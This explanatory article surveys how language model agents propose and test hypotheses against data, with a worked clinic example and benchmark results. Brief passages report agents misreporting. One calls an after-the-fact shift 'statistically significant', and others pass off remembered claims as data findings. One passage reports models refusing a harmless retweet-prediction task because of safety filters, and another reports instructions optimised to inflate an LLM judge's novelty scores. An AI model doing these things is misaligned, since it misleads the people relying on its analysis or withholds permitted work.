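# Can language models generate hypotheses and test them reliably against data?

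## What it means for a language model to explore data by hypothesis

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a short Python program, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Given a table of hospital admissions or company accounts, such an agent can do much of what a human analyst does. It looks over the data, proposes a pattern, runs a query to test it, keeps or replaces it, and eventually writes a report.

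Companies already use agents this way for everyday questions. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe one that runs on GPT-5.2 and answers employees' questions about a data platform with 70,000 datasets. Scientific data is harder to explore this way because nobody knows the answer beforehand, and a wrong finding can look exactly like a right one.

### The model, the scaffold and the loop

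A language model only writes text. *How tool use works*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the input, such as a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Other code runs the query and adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it as more text.

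The scaffold is the program around the model that formats the prompts, passes on the tool calls, appends each result to the history, and repeats this loop until a stopping condition is met, as Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. A scaffold can also fix the whole sequence of steps in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls that a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the steps.

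Most data agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. At each step, the model produces an action based on its context, which is everything that has happened so far. Earlier agents could choose only from a set A of actions that affect the outside world. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is everything one can write in language. An action from L, called a "thought", does not affect the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so affects what the model writes next. Thought, action and observation alternate, and one pass through the three is a query round.

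Yao and colleagues tried this on PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, with questions that it could look up in Wikipedia. They read 200 of its attempts at multi-step questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model could only reason, and none when it could also look things up. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of the failures with lookups, compared with 16% without. In some of those runs, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23% of the failures with lookups.

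Those rates come from a four-year-old model. The same kinds of failure occur with databases, where a query can also run without error and still return a wrong number. Xu and colleagues give the example of a many-to-many join, in which each row of one table matches several rows of another, so the combined table includes the same sale or patient more than once. Their agent investigates and retries when an intermediate result looks wrong, such as when a query returns zero rows, but an inflated total that looks plausible is harder to catch.

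A trace records all the reasoning, tool calls and results in the loop. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores a single patient's hospital records. The agent first requests the list of 27 tables, then retrieves the patient's basic data. Dozens of rounds later, after finding no earlier minor stroke, it counts how many of the patient's 18 admissions list each risk factor for stroke. All 18 list high blood pressure, 17 list diabetes and 15 list heart failure. Anyone with access to the database can rerun those queries. The written reasoning between them is harder to check, because the model produced it alongside its actions and it may not describe what led to them.

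Programs that form hypotheses from data are much older than language models. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began one, DENDRAL, at Stanford in early 1965, as Lederberg (1990) recalls in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments into which an instrument breaks it. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, describe three stages. A planner derived constraints from the data, a generator listed every structure that the constraints allowed, each exactly once, and a tester predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the real one. The generator left out a structure only if an explicit constraint ruled it out, and the program kept a trace of its reasoning steps, though it offered no interactive explanations. However, every hypothesis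 had to be a graph of atoms and bonds, and encoding the chemistry took thousands of hours of work. A language model agent can propose a hypothesis about anything, but its behaviour comes from statistical regularities learned in training rather than a list of rules that people can read, and Ríos-García and colleagues consider how it reaches its conclusions largely closed to inspection. By August 2026, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, could cite several findings by AI systems that laboratories had confirmed, but they described the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

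### What counts as a hypothesis

The usual definition of a data-driven hypothesis comes from *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a set of test tasks for data-analysing agents. Such a hypothesis is a statement about the world whose truth can be inferred from a given dataset using a verification procedure, such as a statistical model. The procedure returns either "supported" or "unsupported".

Each hypothesis has the form "under context *c*, variables *v* have relationship *r*". For example, a hypothesis might be that among men younger than 20, the popularity of a product rises in proportion to age. The context is "men younger than 20", the group for which the hypothesis is supposed to hold. The variables are gender, the consumer's age and the product's popularity. The relationship is "popularity is proportional to age". Hypotheses can also be combined. If a second hypothesis is that popularity falls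 with age among men over 40, the data support the combined hypothesis only if they support both parts.

Part of testing a hypothesis is matching its terms to the data in the table. A question about "land use" may concern a column named "habitat type", and body mass index may have to be computed from height and weight. The verdict also depends on the dataset and the procedure. A statement may be labeled "unsupported" because it is false or because the table holds too little data to test it.

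### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has a table of last year's 12,000 appointments. Each row gives a patient number, the booking date, the appointment date, and whether the patient came. A manager asks an agent what correlates with missed appointments. A second table holds 3,000 appointments from the first months of this year, and the agent is told not to open it until it has a hypothesis worth checking.

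In round one, the agent counts missed appointments by weekday. Patients missed 1,800 of the 12,000 appointments (15%). They missed 480 of 2,400 on Mondays (20%) and 1,320 of 9,600 on other days (13.75%). The agent proposes that the weekday itself matters, so that a patient at this clinic is more likely to miss an appointment on a Monday, other things equal.

The agent now needs a query that could contradict its hypothesis. Counting Mondays again month by month would probably only confirm the gap it already found. The gap might instead arise because Mondays fill up early, so patients book them further ahead and then forget. If the weekday itself matters, the gap should remain among appointments with similar waits between booking and visit. In round two, the agent splits the table at a wait of 14 days.

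| Wait | Missed on Mondays | Missed on other days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days or less | 82 of 800 (10.3%) | 718 of 7,200 (10.0%) |
| More than 14 days | 398 of 1,600 (24.9%) | 602 of 2,400 (25.1%) |

The gap between Mondays and other days has disappeared in both rows. Mondays looked worse because two thirds of Monday appointments had long waits, compared with a quarter on other days. The agent replaces the weekday hypothesis with a new one, that patients at this clinic miss appointments more often when the wait exceeds 14 days.

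This hypothesis could fail too, because patients who accept long waits may be less dependable. In round three, the agent therefore compares patients with themselves. It finds 1,000 who had exactly one long-wait appointment and one short-wait appointment. They missed 240 of the long-wait appointments and 110 of the short-wait ones, so the hypothesis survives this test.

In round four, the agent opens the second table, having already fixed the hypothesis and the 14-day cut-off. Patients in this table missed 236 of 1,000 long-wait appointments (23.6%) and 212 of 2,000 short-wait ones (10.6%).

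The agent stops here because no further query on these columns could show whether long waits cause patients to miss appointments. Long-wait appointments may be routine check-ups that patients care less about, and neither table records what an appointment was for. The report should state that patients missed long-wait appointments more than twice as often as short-wait ones, both in each period and when each patient was compared with themselves. It should also state that the weekday made no visible difference when waits were matched, and that the manager can't determine from these data whether shorter waits would bring more patients in.

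### Chance, belief, and looking before testing

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference and the assumptions of the test held. The p-value for the Monday gap in round one is far below one in a billion, but the Monday hypothesis was still wrong. A small p-value is evidence that a gap isn't due to chance, but it provides no information about waiting times.

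A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose the manager had given the Monday hypothesis a prior of 0.6, and estimated that gaps as small as those in round two had a probability of 0.05 if the hypothesis were true and 0.9 if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.08.

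Round four differs in kind from the earlier rounds. In exploratory analysis, the analyst searches data for hypotheses and may slice the table in any way that seems promising. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand, on data that played no part in suggesting it. Both are legitimate, but reporting an exploratory result as confirmatory is misleading, because a pattern found by searching a table will usually look strong in that same table.

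Agents do this readily. In another trace that Liu and colleagues print, an agent explores 92 days of one person's phone and movement data. It notices a shift at day 28, compares the days before with the days after, and finds that phone unlocks rose from about 34 a day to 102. In its final report, the agent calls the change "statistically significant". But it had picked day 28 because the data changed there, and an ordinary before-and-after test at a date picked that way will find "significant" shifts far too often, even in a series that varies only at random. The tripling may well be real, but the "statistically significant" label gives no extra reason to think so.

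Exploration also differs in who supplies the question. In goal-driven exploration a person does, as the clinic manager did. Xu and colleagues give a harder example, asking which pairs of pickup and drop-off areas in New York have the least reliable taxi times, and when the variation occurs. In open-ended exploration the agent must find its own questions. Liu and colleagues give it a database, SQL and Python, and a starting instruction that amounts to "start analysing this user". The agent still gets some guidance, because their standing instructions tell it to keep exploring, to make its queries more complex as it goes, and to finish only when it can gather nothing more. Either kind of exploration can include a confirmatory test if someone has held back some data.

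### Four senses of "reliable"

Whether agents can do all this reliably depends on what "reliably" means. People use the word for at least four properties, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The most basic requirement is that the findings are true, and an agent's claim that they are is not enough to show this. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. A free-text report on data often has no such record to check against, and reading thousands of reports by hand is slow. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against instructions or a list of known facts. An LLM judge is cheap and can handle free wording, but it makes errors, so its scores need to be checked against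 human scores.

Reliability can also mean a sound process. An agent might have told the clinic manager that long waits were to blame without querying the booking dates, because that explanation is common in its training text about clinics. The answer would have been correct and would have passed a test that checks only answers, but the same explanation may be wrong for the next clinic. To examine the process, Ríos-García and colleagues label each step in a trace by what it does (forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, justifying a conclusion, updating a belief, committing to a hypothesis) and then map which steps draw on which.

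Reliability also means getting the same answer on repeated runs. The same agent with the same table and the same prompt can take a different path each time. Ríos-García and colleagues use a measure called Pass^k, the probability that all *k* independent attempts succeed. This measure is strict, since an agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task will succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the answer is right, because an agent that always stopped after round one would blame Mondays every time.

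Finally, the agent must choose which questions to ask. An agent could use careful tests and correctly find, on every run, that older patients visit the clinic more often, but the manager would learn nothing new. Liu and colleagues call the ability to decide what is worth investigating "investigatory intelligence", and distinguish it from "executional intelligence", the ability to carry out a set task. A person who supplies the question has already done much of the choosing, but in open-ended exploration the agent must do all of it.

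## Proposing hypotheses from incomplete evidence

In the clinic example, the agent's first hypothesis came from a count by weekday. It could have used the same columns to propose that attendance falls in summer, that a patient who misses one appointment tends to miss the next, or that a handful of patients account for most of the gaps. An agent that proposes only one hypothesis may never consider the right one. It needs several candidates that fit the known facts, differ from one another and could fail a test. Researchers have had models produce such candidates from a description of the data, from labelled examples, and from a case file without its conclusion.

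### Descriptions and labelled examples

At a minimum, a model can work from a description of the data. *EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,475 NASA datasets about the Earth. A neural network that had learned which datasets past papers used together picked 200 new pairs. GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the names and abstracts of the two datasets in a pair and wrote a question, a testable claim, a method of analysis and an expected finding. One of the 160 resulting hypotheses is that magnetic anomalies beneath the Antarctic ice predict the friction at its base. The models never opened the datasets, and language models scored the hypotheses just by reading them, so the scores measure only plausibility.

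Labelled examples allow a program to check each proposal as it goes. HypoGeniC, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, does this with a running score. Suppose the task is to predict which of two tweets got more retweets. The model reads a few pairs with their outcomes and writes a first bank of hypotheses, for example that tweets containing a direct request to retweet do better. For each new pair, the program takes the *k* hypotheses with the highest reward, has the model predict the winner from each of them separately, and updates their rewards:

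reward of hypothesis *i* = (share of its predictions that were correct) + α × √(log *t* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *t* is the number of examples so far, *n*ᵢ is the number on which the program has tried hypothesis *i*, and α sets the weight given to exploration. If α = 0.5 and *t* = 100, a hypothesis with 56 correct predictions out of 80 has a reward of 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82. One with 6 correct out of 10 has a reward of 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so the program tries it next, although it has been less accurate. The second term shrinks as the program tries a hypothesis more often, so one that was merely lucky or untested loses its advantage.

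When enough hypotheses fail on the same pair, the program adds that pair to a bank of wrong examples. Once the bank is full, the model reads those pairs and writes new hypotheses to explain them, and the program keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards, old or new. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, this step produces the hypothesis that naming particular people, places or organisations earns more retweets.

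HypoGeniC was tested on three models from 2023 (GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral) with 200 training examples per task. Compared with prompts that included three examples, it improved accuracy by 13.9% at spotting fake hotel reviews and by 3.3% at picking the more popular of two headlines. The 24.9% gain at predicting retweets is inflated, because safety filters made some models refuse the task in the comparison runs. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of a hypothesis, since a rule that only tracks the real cause of retweets can still help a model predict them.

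HypoGeniC is also limited because the model judges one example at a time. It can't test whether a comment persuades more people when it is among the longest in its thread, because that requires the rest of the thread. ExperiGen, the system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), adds a code interpreter that can compute such features. When Qwen3-32B proposed and tested the hypotheses, ExperiGen had the highest accuracy in 9 of 10 comparisons, a relative gain of 6–17% over earlier hypothesis generators.

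### Case files without the conclusion

An engineer facing a server outage has neither a tidy table nor labelled examples, just logs, timestamps and a few odd readings. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, built a benchmark called HypoArena to test how well models propose hypotheses at that stage. It has 988 cases in six domains:

- 244 from biomedical research articles
- 218 from submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference
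- 163 from social science journals, mostly on marketing and business
- 114 from the quarterly filings of large US companies, paired with analysts' commentary
- 146 from public post-mortems of IT failures
- 103 from US government reports on transport and chemical accidents

All of these documents were written after their authors knew the answer, so an agent running GPT-5.4 removes it. For accidents, outages and filings, the agent keeps the measurements, timestamps and operator actions and deletes conclusions about causes. Even the introduction of a research paper tends to lead up to the authors' idea, so the agent blends the paper's background with older literature, using a search tool that excludes anything dated after the paper's publication. It then extracts the original hypothesis and its supporting evidence as a hidden reference.

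A second agent checks that the case file doesn't reveal the reference, that the reference is faithful to the source document, and that the case file contains enough to support it. For accident cases, it is instructed to reject even phrases such as "contributed to". If a check fails, the first agent gets written feedback and tries again, until the case passes or the round limit is reached.

Human experts audited 60 cases, 20 each from biomedicine, finance and social science. They judged whether the case file was informative, whether it left room for other hypotheses, whether the reference captured the source's claims, and whether the evidence supported the reference. Overall, 92% of cases passed on all four criteria, with 100% passing in finance, 95% in social science and 80% in biomedicine. The experts did not directly judge whether the file gave the answer away, and the audit didn't cover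 the other three domains, so protection against leaks depends largely on the second agent.

Models submit one hypothesis per research case and as many as they like for the rest, each with evidence or a plan for testing it. An LLM judge, seed-2.0-pro, compares submissions on six dimensions. Three concern each hypothesis:

- **Contextual grounding:** does it rest on specific facts in the case file?
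- **Inferential insight:** does it go beyond restating them?
- **Evidential justification:** does the evidence support it without overclaiming?

The others concern the whole set, where a model may submit several:

- **Hypothesis-space breadth:** does it cover several well-supported directions?
- **Directional distinctness:** are the hypotheses really different from each other?
- **Analytical utility:** could an investigator act on them?

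Whether a hypothesis is true is not among the six.

The judge reads two submissions for the same case and gives one of five verdicts, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". A scores 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 accordingly. Since a judge may favour whichever submission it reads first, it judges every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and A's final score is the average. If the judge finds A better when A comes first but calls a tie when A comes second, A gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625.

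A Bradley–Terry–Davidson model turns thousands of such results into one ranking. It assigns each competitor *i* a strength πᵢ and estimates how often *i* should beat *j*:

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + θ√(πᵢπⱼ))

The parameter θ controls how common ties are. Competitors with strengths πᵢ and πⱼ tie with probability θ√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + θ√(πᵢπⱼ)). With strengths of 4 and 1 and θ = 0.5, the stronger competitor wins two thirds of the time, ties one sixth of the time and loses one sixth of the time. Zhong and colleagues report the fitted strengths as ratings around a baseline of 1500. The reference also competes, and the judge does not know which submission it is.

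| Rank | Competitor | Mean rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1654 | 71.3% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1653 | 71.4% |
| 3 | GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 70.7% |
| 4 | *Reference* | 1591 | 57.8% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.6 | 1583 | 58.2% |
| 6 | GLM-5.1 | 1582 | 59.1% |
| 7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1535 | 46.1% |
| 8 | Qwen 3.6 Max | 1509 | 42.2% |
| 9 | MiniMax M2.7 | 1499 | 37.0% |
| 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1485 | 36.3% |
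| 11 | GLM-5 | 1464 | 32.8% |
| 12 | MiniMax M2.5 | 1424 | 22.9% |
| 13 | GPT-5.4 mini | 1422 | 23.7% |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1394 | 20.7% |
| 15 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1346 | 14.7% |
| 16 | Kimi K2.5 | 1290 | 9.2% |

The three models at the top of this table did not necessarily beat human experts. GPT-5.4 took the reference hypotheses from documents that experts had written for other purposes, and where a document stated no hypothesis, GPT-5.4 inferred one from the methods and results. The judge also gives no credit for being right, so a wrong explanation that is broader and better argued could beat the cause that an accident board established.

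The reference's rank also depends on how submissions are scored. A second judge, mimo-v2-pro, ranked it seventh. When the first judge instead gave each submission a score from 1 to 5, the reference came first. The table supports only the narrower claim that an LLM judge comparing texts side by side preferred the best models' hypotheses to ones extracted from expert documents.

The ranking of the models is better supported. Experts made 1,500 pairwise comparisons in biomedicine, finance and social science, and their overall ranking correlated with the judge's at 0.90 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was much higher in finance (0.97) than in biomedicine (0.53). However, there were few comparisons for each pair of models. Both the experts and the judge ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro last in biomedicine and finance in this sample, but it ranks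 in the middle in both fields on the full set of cases. The published comparison with experts also leaves out the reference, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the models' hypotheses to the reference.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the models 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, such as listing competing hypotheses and checking each against the evidence, or laying out events in order. A model could choose several and apply them in sequence before answering. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. A model's initial strength barely predicted whether it would benefit. In some traces, a model worked out several good explanations in the intermediate steps but left most of them out of its final list.

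### Planting the answer

Researchers can check whether a model's hypotheses are right by using synthetic data, for which they already know the answer. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in five synthetic domains and adds seven real tasks, for 194 datasets in all. For each synthetic task, the researchers choose some hidden features, such as whether a student has an A in maths, and a rule that links them to an outcome. The rule is either a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, or a small decision tree, in which one feature can matter only in combination with another. They then turn the features into text, and the model has to work out from the texts and outcomes which features matter and how.

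The score is the hypothesis discovery rate, which is the share of true features found multiplied by the average correctness of the relationships stated for them. If the rule uses four features and a model finds three, with relationships rated 1, 1 and 0.5, the rate is 0.75 × 0.83, or about 0.63. GPT-4o does the rating, and it agreed with human annotators on 89% of the judgments about features. Wrong extra hypotheses don't lower the rate, so it measures coverage and not precision.

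With one feature and no noise, HypoGeniC using DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B recovered 93.8% of the planted hypotheses, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 75.0%. Randomly flipping some of the outcomes cut the DeepSeek model's rate to 40.0%, and adding irrelevant features cut it to 38.3%. Recovery stayed high for two-feature combinations, but the best rate at the deepest combinations was 38.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the way recovery changes with difficulty is more informative now than the exact rates.

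Newer models still have trouble when nobody narrows the search for them. In *Searching for What Matters* (2026), researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon built OpenHypBench, which hides 351 mechanisms in 15 large tables, each with 53 to 65 columns and at least a million rows. An agent gets only a table and the name of an outcome. It might hypothesize, for example, that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the chance of losing a customer by six percentage points. To check this, the evaluator changes the variable in the hidden simulator, regenerates the data and measures the effect on the outcome. To count as correct, the claim must have the right form, direction and conditions, and an effect size within 10% of the true one.

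All the language model systems in this test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did best among the existing systems. Of its distinct hypotheses, 31% were correct, and it found 39% of the planted mechanisms. The corresponding figures were 47% and 51% for HypAgent, the researchers' own system, and 9% and 16% for a plain ReAct loop.

Of the 172 mechanisms HypAgent missed, it failed to find the relevant variable in only 53. It got the form of the relationship wrong in 87 and the size of the effect wrong in 32. It did better with more rows of data and worse with more columns. Counting all of these errors as misses is a demanding standard, since an analyst might be glad of a lead with the right variable and an effect size that is 20% off. But a hypothesis with the wrong threshold or subgroup would fail when someone acted on it.

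### Data or memory

The clinic agent could have blamed long waits from memory, without looking at the data. Memory is a good source of hypotheses, and human scientists rely on it too. It becomes a problem when an agent presents a remembered claim as a finding from the data, or overlooks what is unusual about the dataset because it favors claims it remembers.

The simplest way to test whether a model's hypotheses draw on the data is to withhold the data. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) does this for HypoGeniC and two simpler methods by removing the labelled examples, and *HypoBench* has models write hypotheses from the task description alone. On HypoBench's real tasks, predictions based on those hypotheses were 62–63% accurate on data from new sources. Predictions based on HypoGeniC's hypotheses, which came from examples, were 70–78% accurate, so the examples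 helped.

In some invented worlds, a high recovery rate may be evidence of good guessing. Without seeing any data, all four models in the same test recovered more than half of the planted hypotheses in the easiest college admission and shoe sales tasks, because the planted rules were obvious ones, such as that students with good grades get in. They recovered less than 20% in the election and personality tasks.

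A second version of the admission task reverses the expected rule and admits students with an F in maths, so models can't find it by guessing from their expectations. Three of the four models could still learn such rules from the data when few features were involved, but GPT-4o-mini struggled even then. On the harder versions, the average recovery rate fell below 15%.

OpenHypBench keeps the column names of real datasets but replaces the mechanisms behind them, so published findings about the original data may no longer hold. Even so, a language model that couldn't run code found 33% of the planted mechanisms. One reason may be that Claude Opus 4.8 suggested the mechanisms, and another Claude model might propose similar ones. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) run a cleaner version of this test on their own system, using altered physical laws for which the textbook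 equations are wrong. Another option is to replace column names with neutral codes, but this also prevents an analyst from using legitimate background knowledge, such as the fact that blood pressure can't be negative.

To test models on real findings they haven't seen, researchers can use recent documents. *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* splits its test cases by publication date into findings a model could have seen and findings it could not. HypoArena takes biomedical papers only from July 2025 onwards and accident reports only from 2025 onwards. It sets no date limit for IT post-mortems, on the grounds that each failure is too specific to appear word for word in training data. But the post-mortems are public web pages, so they may still be in the training data. Date limits also stop working as newer models train on more recent text.

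The most direct evidence comes from changing the numbers while keeping everything else the same. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used two public tables of machine learning results that cover every possible configuration, so they could check any claim exactly. One table, NAS-Bench-201, records the accuracy of a whole family of small image-recognition networks. A typical claim is that a certain change to one connection helps less when another connection is missing. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true, so a claim chosen at random would be true 11% of the time.

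With no data, GPT-6 Astra was right 69% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 79% and Claude Opus 5.5 87%. The models had evidently learned a lot about how such networks behave, from this table or the wider literature. Yang and Shi then had GPT-6 Astra design 100 small experiments before making its proposals. In some runs they gave it the true results, in others the same results in shuffled order, and in others no results.

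| What GPT-6 Astra read | Correct claims, NAS-Bench-201 | Correct claims, HPOBench |
|---|---|---|
| True results | 50% | 95% |
| Shuffled results | about 19% | about 58% |
| No results | about 69% | about 90% |

HPOBench, the other table, covers the settings used to train a simple network. The collapse with shuffled results shows that the model used the numbers, and that false ones could override sound knowledge. True results led the model to make riskier claims, which is why it scored only 50% in the first row, lower than with no results. Yang and Shi account for this risk with "excess truth", which adds up *T* − π over a run's claims, where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the calibrated probability that a panel of other models gave the claim. A true claim that the panel gave a 20% chance earns 0.8, while one it gave a 95% chance earns 0.05. Runs of ten proposals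 scored 0.89 higher with true results than with none on NAS-Bench-201, and 0.85 higher on HPOBench. The data moved the model's claims away from what other models rated as likely, but it also led to more false claims on NAS-Bench-201.

### Near-duplicates

Asking a model for more hypotheses often yields repeats. Yang and Shi collected 240 proposals from 24 runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201 and found only 93 distinct claims. On HPOBench, merging proposals that made the same claim in different words sometimes reduced ten proposals from a single run to six. An agent that counts repeated proposals as independent support will be misled, since they may all come from the same tendency in the model.

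When several explanations fit the same observations, a benchmark that accepts one correct answer can't measure whether a model finds the others. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the whole set of hypotheses a model proposes. This requires a problem small enough to list every explanation that fits, which is rarely possible with real datasets.

One remedy, used in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, is to have a small, cheap model propose hypotheses in batches. The program groups them into families that share a structure and stops sampling when the mix of families no longer changes. A larger model then reads all the hypotheses, writes a main one and some alternatives, and suggests where to look for evidence that would distinguish them. Grouping identifies rewordings of the same hypothesis, but it can't supply a family that the small model never proposes.

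HypAgent instead removes the effects it has already explained from the data. Strong effects tend to dominate a search, so an agent keeps rediscovering them under different names. After accepting a hypothesis, HypAgent fits a linear model on the variables in all its accepted hypotheses, subtracts the predictions from the outcome, and looks for patterns in what remains. In the clinic, it would subtract 25% for each long-wait appointment and 10% for each short-wait one. Mondays would then look like any other day, and the agent would have no reason to propose a hypothesis about them. When the researchers switched this step off, duplicates rose by 68.8%, and both precision and coverage fell. AutoDiscovery, another search system, also removes duplicates from its results.

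An agent can also write a long list of hypotheses and select from it in a separate call. Yang and Shi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 draft 30 claims and then keep the 10 that it believed but expected other models to doubt. Compared with asking for 10 claims directly, this raised excess truth by 1.77 per run and the share of correct claims from 79% to 83%. Claims about two active connections rose from 3% to 20% of the total, and 77% of them were true. Choosing 10 of the 30 at random gave almost none of the gain, so the selection mattered more than the longer list. But the gain depended on a few recurring claims. Without the 10 most influential ones, it disappeared against one batch of direct runs and shrank to 0.48 against another. The model's separately stated beliefs also didn't match the selection rule, so it isn't clear how it chose.

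Rewarding novelty directly made the hypotheses less accurate. Yang and Shi had an optimiser rewrite the instructions to raise an LLM judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The new instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those were the types most often true. The judge's ratings went up for all three models tested, while the share of correct claims fell by 46–68%. This was a single optimisation run, but on HPOBench claims of the remaining type were also true far less often than when the models were simply asked for ten hypotheses.

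## Exploring a database over many rounds without a question

The agents that searched OpenHypBench's tables were given an outcome to explain. An analyst who opens an unfamiliar database may not have one, and has to decide what to look at, how far to follow each lead and when to stop. Liu and colleagues built DDR-Bench (Deep Data Research) to measure how well models make these decisions. They released it in February 2026 and presented it that summer at ICML, a machine learning conference.

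### The task and its hidden checklist

An agent in DDR-Bench gets a database, SQL, Python, and the name or number of one patient, person or company. It starts with a list of the tables and a short description of each. It then makes one tool call per round, with all earlier results still in its context, until it writes "FINISH" followed by a report. It gets no question and no limit on rounds, although Liu and colleagues stopped a few runs at 100 rounds because the agent was stuck in a debugging loop. The scaffold adds no planning step, memory or second agent, so the scores depend mainly on the model.

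Each run produces notes on individual rounds and a final report on the whole run. After every round, a separate call to the same model turns the result into a note of one to three sentences, or "NO INSIGHT" if the round revealed nothing. Scoring the notes and the report separately helps to distinguish facts that an agent never found from facts that it found but left out of the report.

| Database | Contents | Entities | Records | Fields | Checklist facts |
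|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Emergency and intensive care patients at a Boston hospital | 100 patients | over 200 million | 318 | 774 |
| GLOBEM | Daily data from phones and wearable sensors | 91 people | over 55,000 | 222 | 435 |
| 10-K | Financial figures from US companies' annual reports | 100 companies | over 3 million | 5,832 | 849 |

There are 291 entities and 2,058 facts in total. The facts about patients come from doctors' notes, and those about companies come from the written parts of annual reports, such as the description of the business and its market risks. The agent never sees these texts. GPT-5 mini extracted the facts, and more than fifty domain experts checked that someone could reasonably infer each one from the tables.

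After a run, GPT-5 mini checks the agent's findings against each fact, which is written as a question and its answer. It classifies the findings as supporting the answer, contradicting it or containing too little information to tell. The score is the share of facts that the findings support.

The sensor data has no hidden text, but the participants filled in surveys before and after the study. Each fact is a change between the two surveys, such as whether a person's anxiety improved, worsened or stayed about the same. Here GPT-5 mini picks one of the three options using only the agent's findings, without seeing the correct answer, and a program checks the choice.

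This scoring is fairly consistent. When Liu and colleagues scored about a tenth of the data five times, the standard deviation was always below 5% of the mean. They also compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts on patients and companies with those of human annotators. The macro F1 score, which is 100% when all verdicts match, was between 90% and 94%. GPT-5 mini sometimes rejected a correct finding because the finding left out an exact number.

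A bigger limitation is that the score ignores findings that aren't on the checklist, whether true or false, so an agent can only gain by reporting more. Some checklist facts also seem hard to infer from the tables, despite the experts' screening. One patient's checklist includes a shrimp allergy and the "signet ring" subtype of stomach cancer. Diagnosis codes may reveal the cancer, but they usually don't record what its cells look like under a microscope. The checklist for American Electric Power, a utility, includes the reasons its earnings rose in 2024, chiefly favourable rulings from the tax authority. Financial tables would show the rise, but an agent seems unlikely to learn about the rulings from them.

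### Scores by model and database

Claude 4.5 Sonnet supported 47.7% of the facts on average, and no other model reached 40%. Each cell below gives the score for the notes and then for the final report.

| Model | Hospital | Sensors | Companies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 34% / 33% | 40% / 39% | 77% / 61% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27% / 28% | 38% / 39% | 61% / 38% | 38.8% |
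| GLM-4.6 | 23% / 24% | 42% / 38% | 60% / 36% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% / 30% | 38% / 38% | 45% / 41% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% / 29% | 37% / 37% | 51% / 31% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% / 34% | 38% / 36% | 38% / 45% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% / 18% | 34% / 35% | 26% / 16% | 25.0% |

The company data separates the models best, with scores for the notes ranging from 9% to 77% across all the models tested. The sensor scores range only from 24% to 42%, and even the best are not far above the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. Always giving the most common answer would do at least as well as random guessing. Daily phone and movement data may contain little information about changes in mood, or the models may be unable to extract it. Either way, a third of the overall score comes from a test that hardly distinguishes good exploration from guessing.

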